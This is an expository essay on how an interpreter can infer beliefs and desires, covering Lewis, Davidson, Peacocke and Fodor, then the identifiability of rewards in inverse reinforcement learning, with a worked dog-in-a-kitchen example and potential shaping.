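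The freedom also disappears if her desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because then every c other than 0 makes 1 + c des(X) negative for some proposition. If only the upper limit is missing, a small positive c could still be allowed. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people have unlimited preferences and see no reason why someone would need them to have beliefs.

### Lewis's interpreter

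In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) gives the interpreter every physical fact about Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what his particles are doing, and how his physical states depend on one another and on his past. This is far more evidence than a list of preferences, but it includes neither Karl's preferences nor descriptions of his actions in terms of what he intends. The interpreter knows that Karl's fingers move along a certain path, but has to work out that Karl is signing a cheque.

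Lewis proposed six principles that connect these facts to Karl's mind. Under the rationalisation principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, he should have beliefs and desires that make that a good thing. Lewis hoped to state this in terms of expected utility, because he regarded decision theory as a systematic version of what everyone already assumes about people.

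Lewis's principle of charity requires Karl to believe and desire roughly what he ought to, given the life he has had. Karl may be wrong about many things if his evidence has misled him, but some common method of learning should lead from our evidence to approximately our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to approximately his. Similarly, a common set of basic values should underlie our desires and Karl's. The match need only be approximate because upbringing affects people differently. Karl may, for example, have learned to like raw eel.

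The other four principles concern language. Karl and the people he talks to should generally try to speak truthfully and expect this of one another. The meanings of his sentences should follow from a finite set of rules. The sentences he is disposed to utter should usually express his beliefs, and his beliefs and desires should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Davidson's interpreter works with Karl's sentences from the start. Lewis prefers to find Karl's beliefs and desires first, using Karl's evidence and behaviour and treating his speech as just more behaviour, and then to work out what his words mean. Lewis suspected that the problem of finding beliefs and meanings from the sentences Karl holds true might have many solutions when taken alone, even if the whole problem of interpretation had only one.

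Lewis accepted some indeterminacy. Different grammars may give the same truth conditions to all of Karl's sentences. If no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly, several compromises may also be equally good, as may happen with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he would not accept that two interpretations could satisfy every principle perfectly and still differ on what Karl believes. If someone proved there were two, he would conclude that there must be another principle nobody had found. This makes his view hard to refute, but he then needs a principle for choosing between values of c.

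### The trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that existing decision theory cannot provide what the interpreter needs. They assume there is a fact about what an agent, Karla, believes and desires, and ask whether someone who knew all the physical facts could deduce it. A theorem that helped with this would have to apply to ordinary people, lead to a single interpretation, and start from information the interpreter could get without already knowing Karla's mind. They think every existing theorem fails at least one of these tests.

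Jeffrey's theory leads to *underdetermination*. In one example, Karla compares the proposition that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career with the proposition that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career. She presumably has a view about which is more likely, but both would be good news, so her preferences may be consistent with either proposition being more likely.

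Savage's theory avoids this with stronger assumptions, but they lead to the problem of *inapplicability*. If people had to satisfy his axioms to have beliefs and desires, nobody would have any. His theory also faces the problem of *inaccessibility*, because the theorist draws up the lists of states, acts and consequences. Karla may not divide up the possibilities that way, and her movements alone would not show whether she does.

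James Joyce keeps Jeffrey's theory but adds a ranking of propositions by how confident the agent is in them. If this ranking satisfies the right conditions, it and her preferences together determine a single set of credences. However, Joyce treats comparative confidence as a basic psychological fact that cannot be derived from preferences. The interpreter would therefore have to start with some of the beliefs he is trying to find, though he might not need many, since only c is missing.

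Richard Bradley instead lets the agent rank conditionals. Karla might rather learn that there will be white wine if there is chicken for dinner than that there will be beer if there is beef. Preferences like this can determine her credences, but they are difficult to observe. If a host asks her to choose between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, her choice shows which meal she prefers, not which conditional. Davidson's interpreter could ask which conditional sentence she would rather have true, but Davidson's procedure for finding "not both" would not identify Bradley's conditional, which depends on more than the truth or falsity of its parts.

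### Did Lewis need a theorem?

Elliott replies that Lewis never based his account on a representation theorem, although such theorems helped to inspire it. A theorem's axioms usually require more than the decision theory itself does. For example, Bolker's theorem requires infinitely many propositions, but an agent who ranked only a few could still follow Jeffrey's theory. Lewis also didn't think that people were ideally rational. He thought that in everyday psychology we expect people to be rational enough for us to make sense of them, but also to make mistakes.

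Elliott also denies that Lewis wanted to read preferences directly off choices. He imagines Karl cycling towards someone who is riding in the wrong lane. Karl would most like to change lanes, next to keep going and let the other cyclist move, and least of all to stop. Yet if he were unable to change lanes, he might stop, because he would have to discover that he couldn't change lanes and might then suppose that the other cyclist couldn't either. His choice would show his preferences after this discovery, which may differ from his preferences before it.

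On Elliott's reading, the interpreter should therefore consider what Karl would do if he had different evidence. Karl may fear clowns without ever having met one, and part of what makes this true is that he would run away if he met one. Credences and utilities fit Karl's state only if they would also explain his behaviour after he updated the credences on any evidence he might receive.

The interpreter also has to consider other people. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admits that he had stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way". In his considered view, the correct interpretation of Karl's inner state depends on what that state typically does in people like him. A completely paralysed man can therefore be in pain even though his pain does not make him move.

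Elliott's defence seems to deal with inapplicability, since it doesn't require anyone to satisfy Savage's or Bolker's axioms. It also weakens the charge of inaccessibility. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson say that the interpreter cannot apply charity without knowing how Karla understands her evidence and what she believed before she received it. Elliott answers that Lewis defines experiences, beliefs, desires and intentions together, so the interpreter can look for a solution that fits all of them at once without having to find any of them first.

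This does not remove the underdetermination. Suppose Karl learns e and then chooses between acts A and B. In the simplified model Lewis used to illustrate his view, Karl will choose A if des(A and e) is higher than des(B and e). The rival interpretation replaces each of these numbers, d, with d/(1 + cd), which keeps the higher one higher, so the two interpretations predict the same choices after every possible course of evidence. Looking at other people does not help either, because if a state has the same effects in everyone, the same rival interpretations will fit it in everyone.

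Lewis expected something like this. According to Elliott, he thought that fitting the causal roles of mental states would leave their content badly underdetermined. He therefore added what Elliott calls principles of humanity, which restrict what people can reasonably be taken to believe and want. For example, a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. The principles would also have to rule out an interpretation devised by the philosopher J. Robert G. Williams, on which a person has very little credence in anything beyond her immediate surroundings and doesn't care about it.

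The same principles can plausibly rule out large values of c. If c is large and positive, Karl will start out expecting good things mainly because they would be good. An interpreter who can explain his behaviour without such a strange bias should do so. But the principles are less useful for small values, because some people are a little more hopeful or gloomy than their evidence warrants. Lewis only sketched these principles, as Elliott acknowledges, and he did not specify exactly how hopeful Karl may be.

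Lewis could reply that everyday psychology is too imprecise to settle the matter, so Karl's credences are slightly indeterminate. A realist about credences will reject this answer, along with the similar one about the pessimist at the urn, and might look for a part of Karl's brain that carries his beliefs but not his desires. But everyday psychology may give no guidance on where to look, since Lewis treated the whole system of beliefs and desires as the basic unit and thought that our ordinary concepts specify little about how it divides into smaller states.

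## Peacocke: belief and desire are individuated together

The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke asks what someone must be able to do to have the concept of belief, and whether she could have it without the concept of desire. These are questions about individuation, so, unlike Davidson, he does not offer interpreters a procedure.

### Two schemes of explanation

In *Holistic explanation*, Peacocke (1979) compares explaining what a person does by her beliefs and desires with explaining what she experiences by where she is at a given time and what there is to perceive there. In both cases, two factors together produce a single result.

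An observer who sees someone take an umbrella cannot work out what the person believes without knowing what they want, or what they want without knowing what they believe. A sailor who hears a bell buoy in thick fog faces the same difficulty. She knows she is near the buoy, but it could be at the harbour mouth or off the headland. She needs a chart to work out her position, and she needs to know her position to draw the chart.

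A longer voyage helps, because buoys stay where they are and boats do not jump. If the sailor hears a foghorn ten minutes after the bell, then turns round and hears the bell again ten minutes later, many combinations of chart and route no longer fit what she has heard. The sounds would still fit if she moved the whole chart and her route five miles east. Beliefs and desires also tend to last from one action to the next. Someone who expects rain may take an umbrella at eight and bring in the washing at nine, and the same belief helps to explain both.

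The parallel also suggests why the concepts belong together. To think of the buoy as being there even when she can't hear it, the sailor needs some idea of why she hears it only from certain places. Similarly, to think of thirst as something a man has even while he ignores the glass in front of him, we need some idea of why he ignores it, such as that he doesn't know there is water in it. The parallel is limited, because his belief and desire can make it reasonable for him to drink, but the position of a buoy doesn't make it reasonable to hear a bell.

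### Possession conditions

In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Peacocke treats concepts as the parts of thoughts, much as words are the parts of sentences. He counts two concepts as different if swapping one for the other can turn a trivial thought into an informative one. For example, *now* and *six o'clock* are different concepts because people often need to find out whether it is now six o'clock, but never whether it is now now.

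A *possession condition* states what a thinker must do to have a particular concept, in enough detail to pick out that concept and no other. Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, a long review of the book, sets out the simplest form:

Concept F is the unique concept C to possess which a thinker must meet the condition A(C).

The standard example is "and". A thinker has this concept if there is a concept C for which she finds three steps compelling because of their form: from p and q to pCq, from pCq to p, and from pCq to q. She must find them *primitively* compelling, meaning that she neither infers them from anything else nor needs to justify them by anything else to have the concept.

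Peacocke then gives C the meaning that makes these habits of inference correct, a rule he calls a determination theory. If p and q are both true, pCq must be true, or the step from p and q to pCq would lead from truths to a falsehood. If p is false, pCq must be false, or the step from pCq to p would lead from a truth to a falsehood, and the same holds for q. This settles the truth value of pCq in all four possible cases, and only "and" fits. Without the step from p and q to pCq, a connective that made pCq false in every case would fit as well.

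Most concepts also have a connection to experience. Part of having the concept *red*, for example, is being disposed to judge that something is red when one sees it in suitable conditions. Peacocke can use the word "red" to describe what the thinker responds to, but he can't assume that she already has thoughts about redness, since that would presuppose the ability he wants to explain. He also argues that, unless a concept has an explicit definition, mastering it must partly consist in abilities that don't require concepts. This requirement ensures that the concepts in a family are connected to the world as well as to each other.

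Ludwig doubts that many concepts have conditions as neat as the one for "and". He also finds "primitively compelling" ambiguous. If an inference counts as primitively compelling only when it is valid, Peacocke has included a standard of correctness in a condition he hoped to state in purely psychological terms. If the phrase means only that a thinker feels compelled to make the inference, Peacocke still has to explain why such inferences should be valid. Ludwig would accept that the notion includes correctness, but then Peacocke cannot also use it to explain where correctness comes from.

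### From one concept to a family

Peacocke's condition for the concept of belief, as Ludwig quotes it, has a first-person part and a third-person part. Let R be the relation the thinker takes people to stand in to propositions. When she consciously believes that p and the question comes up, she must find it primitively compelling that she stands in R to p, and she must find it compelling because she has that belief. When she judges that someone else stands in R to p, she must be committed to that person's being in a state that helps make them intelligible in the way her own state of standing in R to p would help make her intelligible. Peacocke offers this only as a necessary condition.

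The condition doesn't mention desire, although a belief makes behaviour intelligible only in combination with a desire. Ludwig objects that the third-person part would fit the concept of desire or intention equally well. If so, the condition needs to specify how the contribution of beliefs differs from that of desires.

For cases where one concept depends on another in this way, Peacocke allows a condition on several concepts at once:

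Concepts F and G are the unique pair C₁ and C₂ to possess which a thinker must meet the condition A(C₁, C₂).

He calls such a family a *local holism*. *Mass* and *force* are a plausible example. Someone with these concepts can use a trolley's greater mass to explain why it picks up speed more slowly when loaded than when empty, if the force is the same. She can also use the greater force to explain why two people get the trolley moving faster than one, if the mass is the same. Block (1996) notes in *Holism, Mental and Semantic* that scientific theories often contain circles of terms like these, which scientists cannot define using terms from outside the theory. He takes this to motivate Lewis's proposal to define such terms by their roles in the theory as a whole.

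*Joint individuation* is a label for the thesis that belief and desire form a family of this kind, and is not one of Peacocke's technical terms. One way to reach the thesis is to combine his 1979 scheme for explaining action with his 1992 form for families. Let R and S be the candidates for belief and desire. The condition might then require a thinker to do the following:

1. When she consciously believes that p, and the question comes up, she finds it compelling that she stands in R to p.
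2. When she consciously wants it to be the case that p, and the question comes up, she finds it compelling that she stands in S to p.
3. If someone stands in S to q, and in R to the proposition that a certain act will bring q about, she takes him to have a reason for that act.
4. If he doesn't perform the act, she is prepared to explain this by something that he does not stand in R to, by something else that he stands in S to, or by an obstacle.

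The requirement about reasons involves both relations in different roles, with S concerning the result and R concerning how to get it. If we exchanged them, the requirement would no longer describe a reason to act. For example, a man who believes that he will be rich, and wishes that buying lottery tickets made people rich, has no reason to buy one.

All this concerns what it takes to have the *concepts* of belief and desire. A toddler can want a biscuit and believe there is one in the tin without having either concept. Ludwig reports that Peacocke rejects the idea that consciously believing something means believing that one believes it. So even if the concepts form a local holism, we need a further argument to show that nobody could have beliefs without desires.

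Peacocke explains the states themselves through the concepts in their contents. He considers John's belief that Lincoln Plaza is square. The possession conditions for *Lincoln Plaza* and for *square* each have a part about perception and a part about judgements made in other circumstances. Together they determine when John must be willing to be in a state for it to be that belief. For example, he must be willing to be in it when he takes his experience at face value and sees something that looks both square and like Lincoln Plaza. Ludwig objects that this description relies on many of John's attitudes, such as taking his experience at face value. On this account, what John is willing to judge mostly fixes the content, and what he wants contributes very little.

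Peacocke later gave up part of this programme. In a review of Peacocke's 2008 book *Truly Understood*, Witmer (2009) explains that Peacocke no longer requires possession conditions to avoid attributing the concept to the thinker. Peacocke now thinks that having a concept involves tacit knowledge of what determines its reference, and that the content of this knowledge may include the concept itself. Witmer asks what purpose a possession condition then serves, since one could always say that having a concept means tacitly knowing what it refers to.

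The change matters for belief and desire because avoiding circularity was one of the main reasons for stating the condition for a family all at once. Peacocke's later account of *pain* doesn't use a family. On that account, to understand that someone else is in pain, a thinker has to grasp that he is a subject like her and is in the same state she is in when she is in pain. Witmer says that neither this account nor Peacocke's later accounts of other mental concepts require her to know anything about the functional roles of mental states. If the same holds for *desire*, she could have that concept without knowing how desires combine with beliefs. What desires are might still depend on how they combine with beliefs, as Lewis thought.

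### Sharing concepts

Local holism is much more modest than what is usually called holism. In his encyclopaedia entry *Holism* (1997), Peacocke asks whether a doctrine attributed to Quine, Davidson, Gadamer and Heidegger might come in more than one version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) defines the global version as the view that a change in the meaning of any one term changes the meanings of all the others. One argument for this view is based on inference. "Squirrel" has inferential links to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia", so if every link contributes to meaning, someone who learns something new about Australia will mean something slightly different by "squirrel".

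Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that, on this view, no two people ever share a concept. If everything a person believes about squirrels contributes to her concept of a squirrel, two people who differ over a single fact about squirrels have different concepts. They can't disagree about that fact, because each is thinking about something slightly different. This would also undermine explaining actions by beliefs and desires. We expect thirsty people who believe there is water in front of them to try to drink it, but this generalisation is useless if no two people can share that belief.

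Local holism avoids this result because only the connections in the possession condition determine which concept a person has. Suppose a woman thinks that people only ever want pleasure, and her brother thinks that they often want to do their duty. Both think that wanting something, together with a belief about how to get it, gives a person a reason to act. They therefore share the concept of desire and disagree about what people desire. They can also disagree about squirrels and still mean the same thing by "want".

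The answer depends on being able to say which connections belong in the possession condition. In *Unpacking a dog*, his review of Peacocke's 1992 book, Fodor argues that nobody can. Someone who has the concept *dog* can infer that a dog bath is a bath for dogs, but she could have the concept without ever having heard of dog baths. Even "dogs are animals" may not belong in the condition. If dogs turned out to be Martian robots, someone who understood the concept perfectly could deny that dogs are animals. To separate the inferences that make up a concept from all the others, Peacocke needs a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, which is the analytic–synthetic distinction that Quine attacked. Fodor and Lepore conclude that if any connections count as part of a concept, there is no good reason not to count them all.

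Fodor also attacks Peacocke's test for when concepts differ. Someone may already know that John understands that bachelors are bachelors, yet still wonder whether he understands that bachelors are unmarried men. By Peacocke's test, this would make *bachelor* and *unmarried man* different concepts, though they are the same if any two concepts are. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* (2001) also calls the distinction between constitutive and other inferences dubious, and Peacocke's account circular. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers, including Peacocke, have become more optimistic about a workable analytic–synthetic distinction, although the question remains controversial.

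Fodor's objection seems stronger for *dog* than for *desire*. We could discover that dogs are robots because we can point to dogs and investigate them. It is less clear what we would be investigating if we set aside the idea that wanting something can give a person a reason to pursue it. But this connection is hard to state exactly. A depressed man may want to see his friends and do nothing about it, and people want it to be sunny at the weekend but can't do anything to bring it about. A condition that allows for such cases has to say what a desire *would* give someone reason to do, and philosophers could easily disagree about how much of that belongs to the concept.

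Fodor's alternative is atomism, on which a concept gets its meaning only from its own causal connection to things in the world. Bilgrami (1998), in *Reference and Naturalism*, argues that atomism can't explain how people think. He uses Saul Kripke's example of Pierre, who learns in Paris that "Londres" is pretty and later settles in an ugly part of London without realising it is the same city. If "Londres" and "London" mean the same because they are connected to the same place, Pierre contradicts himself, although his reasoning is sound. Fodor replies that Pierre uses two different mental names. Bilgrami answers that we can tell whether someone has two mental names only from the inferences he draws, as when someone doesn't realise that Paderewski the politician and Paderewski the pianist are the same man. This helps Peacocke, because explaining why Pierre dreams of visiting Londres while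 complaining about London requires knowing how he thinks of the city as well as which city it is.

### The Martian marionette

If having a belief involves making judgements for the right reasons, what a person does may not be enough to show that she has any beliefs. Peacocke made this point in a 1983 thought experiment, which Byrne quotes. He imagines that a computer on Mars controls a human body without a brain, called the Body. The computer stores a vast but finite list of instructions specifying what a typical human would do in response to each possible stimulus after each possible history. The Body therefore behaves as a human would in any circumstances, but Peacocke holds that it is "just a Martian marionette", with no beliefs or desires.

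The list would have to be enormous. Even if the Body could receive only one of ten different stimuli each second, a single minute would allow 10⁶⁰ different histories, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Nobody could build such a thing, but that doesn't matter to the question of whether it would have a mind.

The 1979 scheme suggests a reason for Peacocke's verdict. The same belief that it will rain leads a woman to take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry and to leave the watering can in the shed if she wants a healthy garden. The computer's list has separate, unconnected entries for the umbrella and the watering can, so someone could change the umbrella entry without affecting what the Body does about the garden. The Body's behaviour fits the pattern of belief and desire, but nothing inside the computer functions as a single belief that combines with different desires.

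Byrne thinks Peacocke's verdict is debatable. He argues that if it mattered that thinking beings with evil intentions were controlling the Body, an ideal interpreter would have to know whether the Martians could think before deciding whether the Body could. But the Martians might be puppets of Venusians, and the Venusians puppets of Plutonians, so she could never reach a decision. Byrne considers both the Martians and the distance to Mars a distraction. He thinks that shrinking the computer to the size of a brain and putting it in the Body's head should make no difference to what we say about the Body's mental life.

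This seems right about the distance, but it doesn't show that the Body has a mind. If the trouble with the computer is that its entries are unconnected, shrinking it to fit in the Body's head makes the Body no more of a thinker. But Byrne's argument does weaken the intuition, since much of the appeal of Peacocke's description comes from the picture of a puppet controlled by somebody else.

Byrne also points out that even if Peacocke is right, an ideal interpreter may still be able to discover all of a person's beliefs. The interpreter's evidence must not include facts about the person's mind, but it could include facts about what is in the person's head, so we could tell her how the computer works. The case is therefore an objection to interpretation based on behaviour alone. Byrne says that Davidson and the philosopher Daniel Dennett both think an interpreter doesn't need to look inside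 the subject's head.

### Peacocke and Davidson compared

Davidson's interpreter looks only at a speaker's attitudes to sentences and at her surroundings, past as well as present. In a later essay, Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact duplicate of him. He denied that the duplicate would have thoughts, because it had never learned its words from contact with the things they stand for. Peacocke's possession conditions include facts about why a person makes a judgement. Someone might accept every inference from "p and q" to "p" because she has memorised a long list of examples, not because of the inferences' form. She would not meet the condition for "and", even if an observer never noticed the difference.

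Another difference is that Davidson applies standards of rationality to a person's attitudes as a whole, while Peacocke ties particular standards to particular concepts. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people rated it more likely that a woman called Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. By Peacocke's condition, these people still have the concept "and" if, when told that Linda is both, they would infer that she is a bank teller. Davidson would also count the Linda judgement as a mistake made by people who are mostly rational, but he does not specify which mistakes a person can make before her word no longer means "and".

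Davidson accepts some indeterminacy, and Byrne explains how an ideal interpreter should handle it. If two physically identical people are in identical surroundings, she should say of both that it is indeterminate whether they have a belief, rather than credit one with it and deny it to the other. Peacocke's possession conditions, by contrast, are supposed to pick out a unique concept. Ludwig finds it extremely implausible that, in general, only one assignment of meanings would make a thinker's habits of inference rational, and says that Peacocke gives no argument for this claim.

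Peacocke can partly resolve the case of the woman at the urn, whose sentence A might be about a red ball or a black one. If the concept that A expresses is one she is disposed to apply when she sees something red, it is the concept *red* even before anyone draws a ball. Davidson's interpreter had to wait for the draw to find this out. But the possession conditions for *red* and *ball* don't determine how confident she is that the ball will be red, so she may still be either a pessimist or someone who trusts what she saw. Since Peacocke lets inner facts count, he can hold that something in her settles which she is, even if nothing she ever does reveals it, but his account of the concepts doesn't specify what that would be.

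## Inferring goals from a policy when the agent's beliefs are known

Davidson's and Lewis's interpreters have to find out what an agent believes as well as what it wants. Most researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) start with an easier problem by assuming that the agent knows how its actions affect the world. Only its goals are then unknown, so the researchers can calculate exactly which goals fit its policy.

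### A dog in a kitchen

Their standard model is the *Markov decision process*. Suppose a dog is always either in the kitchen or in the garden, with an open door between them. These are its two *states*. In each state it has two *actions*, staying there or going through the door. *Transition probabilities*, written p(s′|s, a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Here they are all 0 or 1, because the dog's actions always succeed. The process is "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

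A *reward function* r(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. A *discount factor* β, where 0 ≤ β < 1, makes later rewards count for less. If β is 0.5, a reward one step away counts for half as much as the same reward now, and a reward two steps away counts for a quarter. The agent tries to maximise the discounted total.

The transition probabilities p describe the world, but an agent can plan only with its beliefs about the world. Using the same p for both assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct. Economists call this assumption *rational expectations*. Rawat and Rust (2026) call it strong in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey comparing IRL with similar work in econometrics. The assumption is also convenient, because an observer can estimate p by counting where each action leads and then assume that the agent believes the same probabilities.

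### What flawless behaviour reveals

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in "Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2000). They considered an agent that always takes a best action and whose reward depends only on its state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their main theorem. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

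(P_π − P_a)(I − βP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward in each state, P_π and P_a are the tables of transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − βP_π)⁻¹R gives the expected discounted total reward the agent will collect from each state by following its policy. The theorem therefore requires that, in every state, the policy's action lead to next states whose total is, on average, at least as high as under any other action.

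Suppose the dog always goes out and then stays out. The condition reduces to R(garden) ≥ R(kitchen). We can't infer from this how much better the dog likes the garden, or even whether it does, because a dog that likes both places equally might behave the same way. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but nothing in the dog's behaviour shows that it is the right one.

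Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds. *Representational* ambiguity remains whatever experiments we run. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every reward, leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged in every possible environment, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Davidson's comparison with temperature scales suits this ambiguity well. Amin and Singh also include the possibility that the agent is indifferent to everything, since no behaviour could rule it out.

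*Experimental* ambiguity exists because two really different reward functions may lead to the same behaviour in a single environment. A psychologist studying a mouse in a maze can reduce this ambiguity by rebuilding the maze. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities for a fixed set of states and actions needs only a small number of experiments to remove it completely. An experimenter with a limited list of environments can do nearly as well as possible by always choosing the one expected to reveal most.

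### The reward formula

An agent that sometimes takes worse actions can reveal more than one that never does, because the frequency of its lapses may depend on how much worse those actions are. The usual model is the *softmax* policy:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. Q(s, a) is the worth of taking action a in state s, counting both the immediate reward and what comes later:

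Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′|s, a)V(s′).

V(s′) is the value of being in state s′, and σ is the noise level. The agent nearly always takes the best action when σ is close to 0, and chooses almost at random when σ is very large.

Rawat and Rust explain that economists and computer scientists arrived at this formula from different assumptions. Economists assume that the agent always does what it likes best, but that some of its reasons are hidden from the observer and vary from moment to moment. In much of IRL, the agent receives an extra reward for varying its behaviour. Other IRL researchers use a similar formula and treat departures from the best action as mistakes. If the dog leaves a garden it likes, it may have smelled something in the kitchen, it may enjoy variety, or it may have made a mistake.

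The value of a state in this model is a kind of smoothed maximum of the Qs:

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ).

This lets us write the policy as π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/σ). Taking logarithms gives σ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If we replace Q by its definition and rearrange, we get

r(s, a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − β Σ p(s′|s, a)V(s′).

The observer knows everything on the right except V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that V can be any function of the state. If we choose any V and calculate r from the formula, Q(s, a) equals σ log π(a|s) + V(s). Its smoothed maximum is V(s) + σ log Σ π(a|s), which equals V(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. The chosen V therefore satisfies the equation that defines the value of a state. That equation has only one solution for each reward function, so V is the agent's true value function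 under these rewards, and the softmax policy is the one we observed.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers for each state, because the k action probabilities must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

### Three dogs with one policy

Suppose that the dog chooses the garden with a probability of 0.8 wherever it is, by going out if it is in the kitchen and by staying put if it is in the garden. Let σ be 1 and β be 0.5. For a dog in the kitchen, the formula implies that

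[r(kitchen, go out) − r(kitchen, stay)] + β[V(garden) − V(kitchen)] = log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39.

The first bracket is what the dog gains immediately by going out, and the second is the improvement in its prospects. The policy determines only the sum of the two, much as the umbrella buyer's choices determined only the product of her credence and her loss. Three dogs, Dash, Echo and Fig, could all have this policy.

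| | Value of kitchen / garden | Kitchen: go out | Kitchen: stay | Garden: stay | Garden: go in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash | 3.22 / 3.22 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Echo | 3.22 / 5.99 | 0 | 0 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Fig | 7.22 / 3.22 | 5.39 | 2 | 1.39 | −2 |

For example, Echo's reward for staying in the garden is log 0.8 + 5.99 − 0.5 × 5.99, or about 2.77. Dash likes choosing the garden, while Echo likes being there, and her reward doesn't depend on what she does next. Fig gets more reward from staying in the kitchen than from staying in the garden, but he loves going out and hates coming in. His reward function is strange, but it fits as well as the others.

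Raising both values by the same amount adds a constant to every reward, which doesn't change behaviour. The policy therefore leaves open only one number that matters here, the difference between the value of the garden and the value of the kitchen. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume an agent that considers only its next move, which in this example means assuming the dog is Dash.

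Cao and colleagues also show the problem in a simulation with ten states and five actions. They generated a random reward function, calculated its softmax policy, and then searched for rewards that would reproduce that policy, starting from six random guesses. The search reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not find the true rewards. More data would not have helped, because the search already used the exact policy and transition probabilities.

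### Potential shaping

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had already described the relation between these dogs in 1999. They considered what one could add to an agent's rewards without changing which policies are best. Their answer, *potential shaping*, starts from any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds

βΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on receives an extra βΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then β²Φ(s₂) − βΦ(s₁) after discounting, and so on. Each positive term cancels the negative term that follows it, and over an endless journey only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent is already in s₀ and can't do anything about that.

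We can turn Echo's reward function into Dash's by setting the potential at 0 in the kitchen and 2.77 in the garden. This adds 0.5 × 2.77, or 1.39, for going out, and subtracts 1.39 for staying in the garden and 2.77 for going in. Dash is rewarded on the way to the garden and Echo once she is there, but the discount makes the two rewards equally attractive. The reward formula implies that any two reward functions that fit the same softmax policy in a given environment differ by a potential in this way, once we average over the states each action may lead to.

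### Removing the ambiguity

Now suppose someone locks the door while the dog is in the kitchen. The dog remains there whether or not it tries to go out, so its prospects are the same either way. If its rewards for the two actions are unchanged, its choice depends only on those rewards. Dash will try the door 80% of the time, Echo 50% and Fig 97%. The rate at which the dog tries the door therefore gives the first bracket in the equation. Subtracting that bracket from 1.39 and dividing by β gives the second.

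Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose we know the policies of two softmax agents that have the same reward function but act in different environments or have different discount factors. If the two cases differ enough, either no reward function fits both policies or only one does, up to a constant. If none fits, we learn that one of the assumptions is wrong.

The rewards an observer infers in each case depend on an unknown value function, so he has two value functions to find. The cases differ "enough" if any change to these functions, other than adding constants, would make the rewards he infers differ between the two cases. This condition fails when the agents' actions have too little effect on what happens. If someone carried the dog in and out regardless of what it did, its behaviour could show which actions it liked but not which room it liked.

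Two discount factors are enough in the dog's case. A dog that had Echo's rewards but ignored the future would go out only half the time, even with the door open. Cao and colleagues had used a discount factor of 0.95 in their simulation. When they added the policy of an agent with the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.25, the search consistently found the true rewards up to a constant, with some numerical error.

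A deadline can help similarly. If the dog has one move left before its owner takes it home, and we know how much it values being in each place when that happens, we can infer its immediate rewards from its last choice. Cao and colleagues prove that we can identify an agent's rewards up to a constant by watching it over a limited period. This requires that the rewards not change over time, that the agent can reach every state, and that its actions vary enough in where they lead.

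All these results assume that the observer knows the policies exactly. With real data the observer has to estimate them, and Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimates may lead to large errors in the inferred rewards if the two cases barely differ. For example, we would learn much less about the rewards from a door that stuck once in a hundred tries than from a locked one.

### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

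The experiment with the locked door assumes that the dog gets the same reward for trying to go out whether or not it succeeds. That may be true of a dog that enjoys pushing at doors. But if Dash's reward of 1.39 is for ending up in the garden, he gets nothing for trying a locked door. Fig would likewise get 2 for staying in the kitchen, whether or not he tried the door. All three dogs would then try the locked door half the time, so the experiment would not distinguish them.

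In that case, no other change to the transition probabilities would distinguish them either. The terms in potential shaping cancel along whatever path a dog takes, so it doesn't matter how likely each path is. To distinguish the dogs, we would have to change how much they care about the future.

| Chance that a dog in the kitchen tries to go out | Dash | Echo | Fig |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first observed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
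| With a treat worth 1 for every choice of the garden | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Door locked, rewards depend on where the dog ends up | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Door locked, rewards depend on what the dog tries to do | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Door open, dog ignores the future | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

Whether an ambiguity matters thus depends on what we want to predict. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between using IRL to imitate an agent and using it to understand what the agent wants. Imitation only requires inferred rewards that help to reproduce the agent's behaviour, while understanding its preferences requires rewards that match them as closely as possible.

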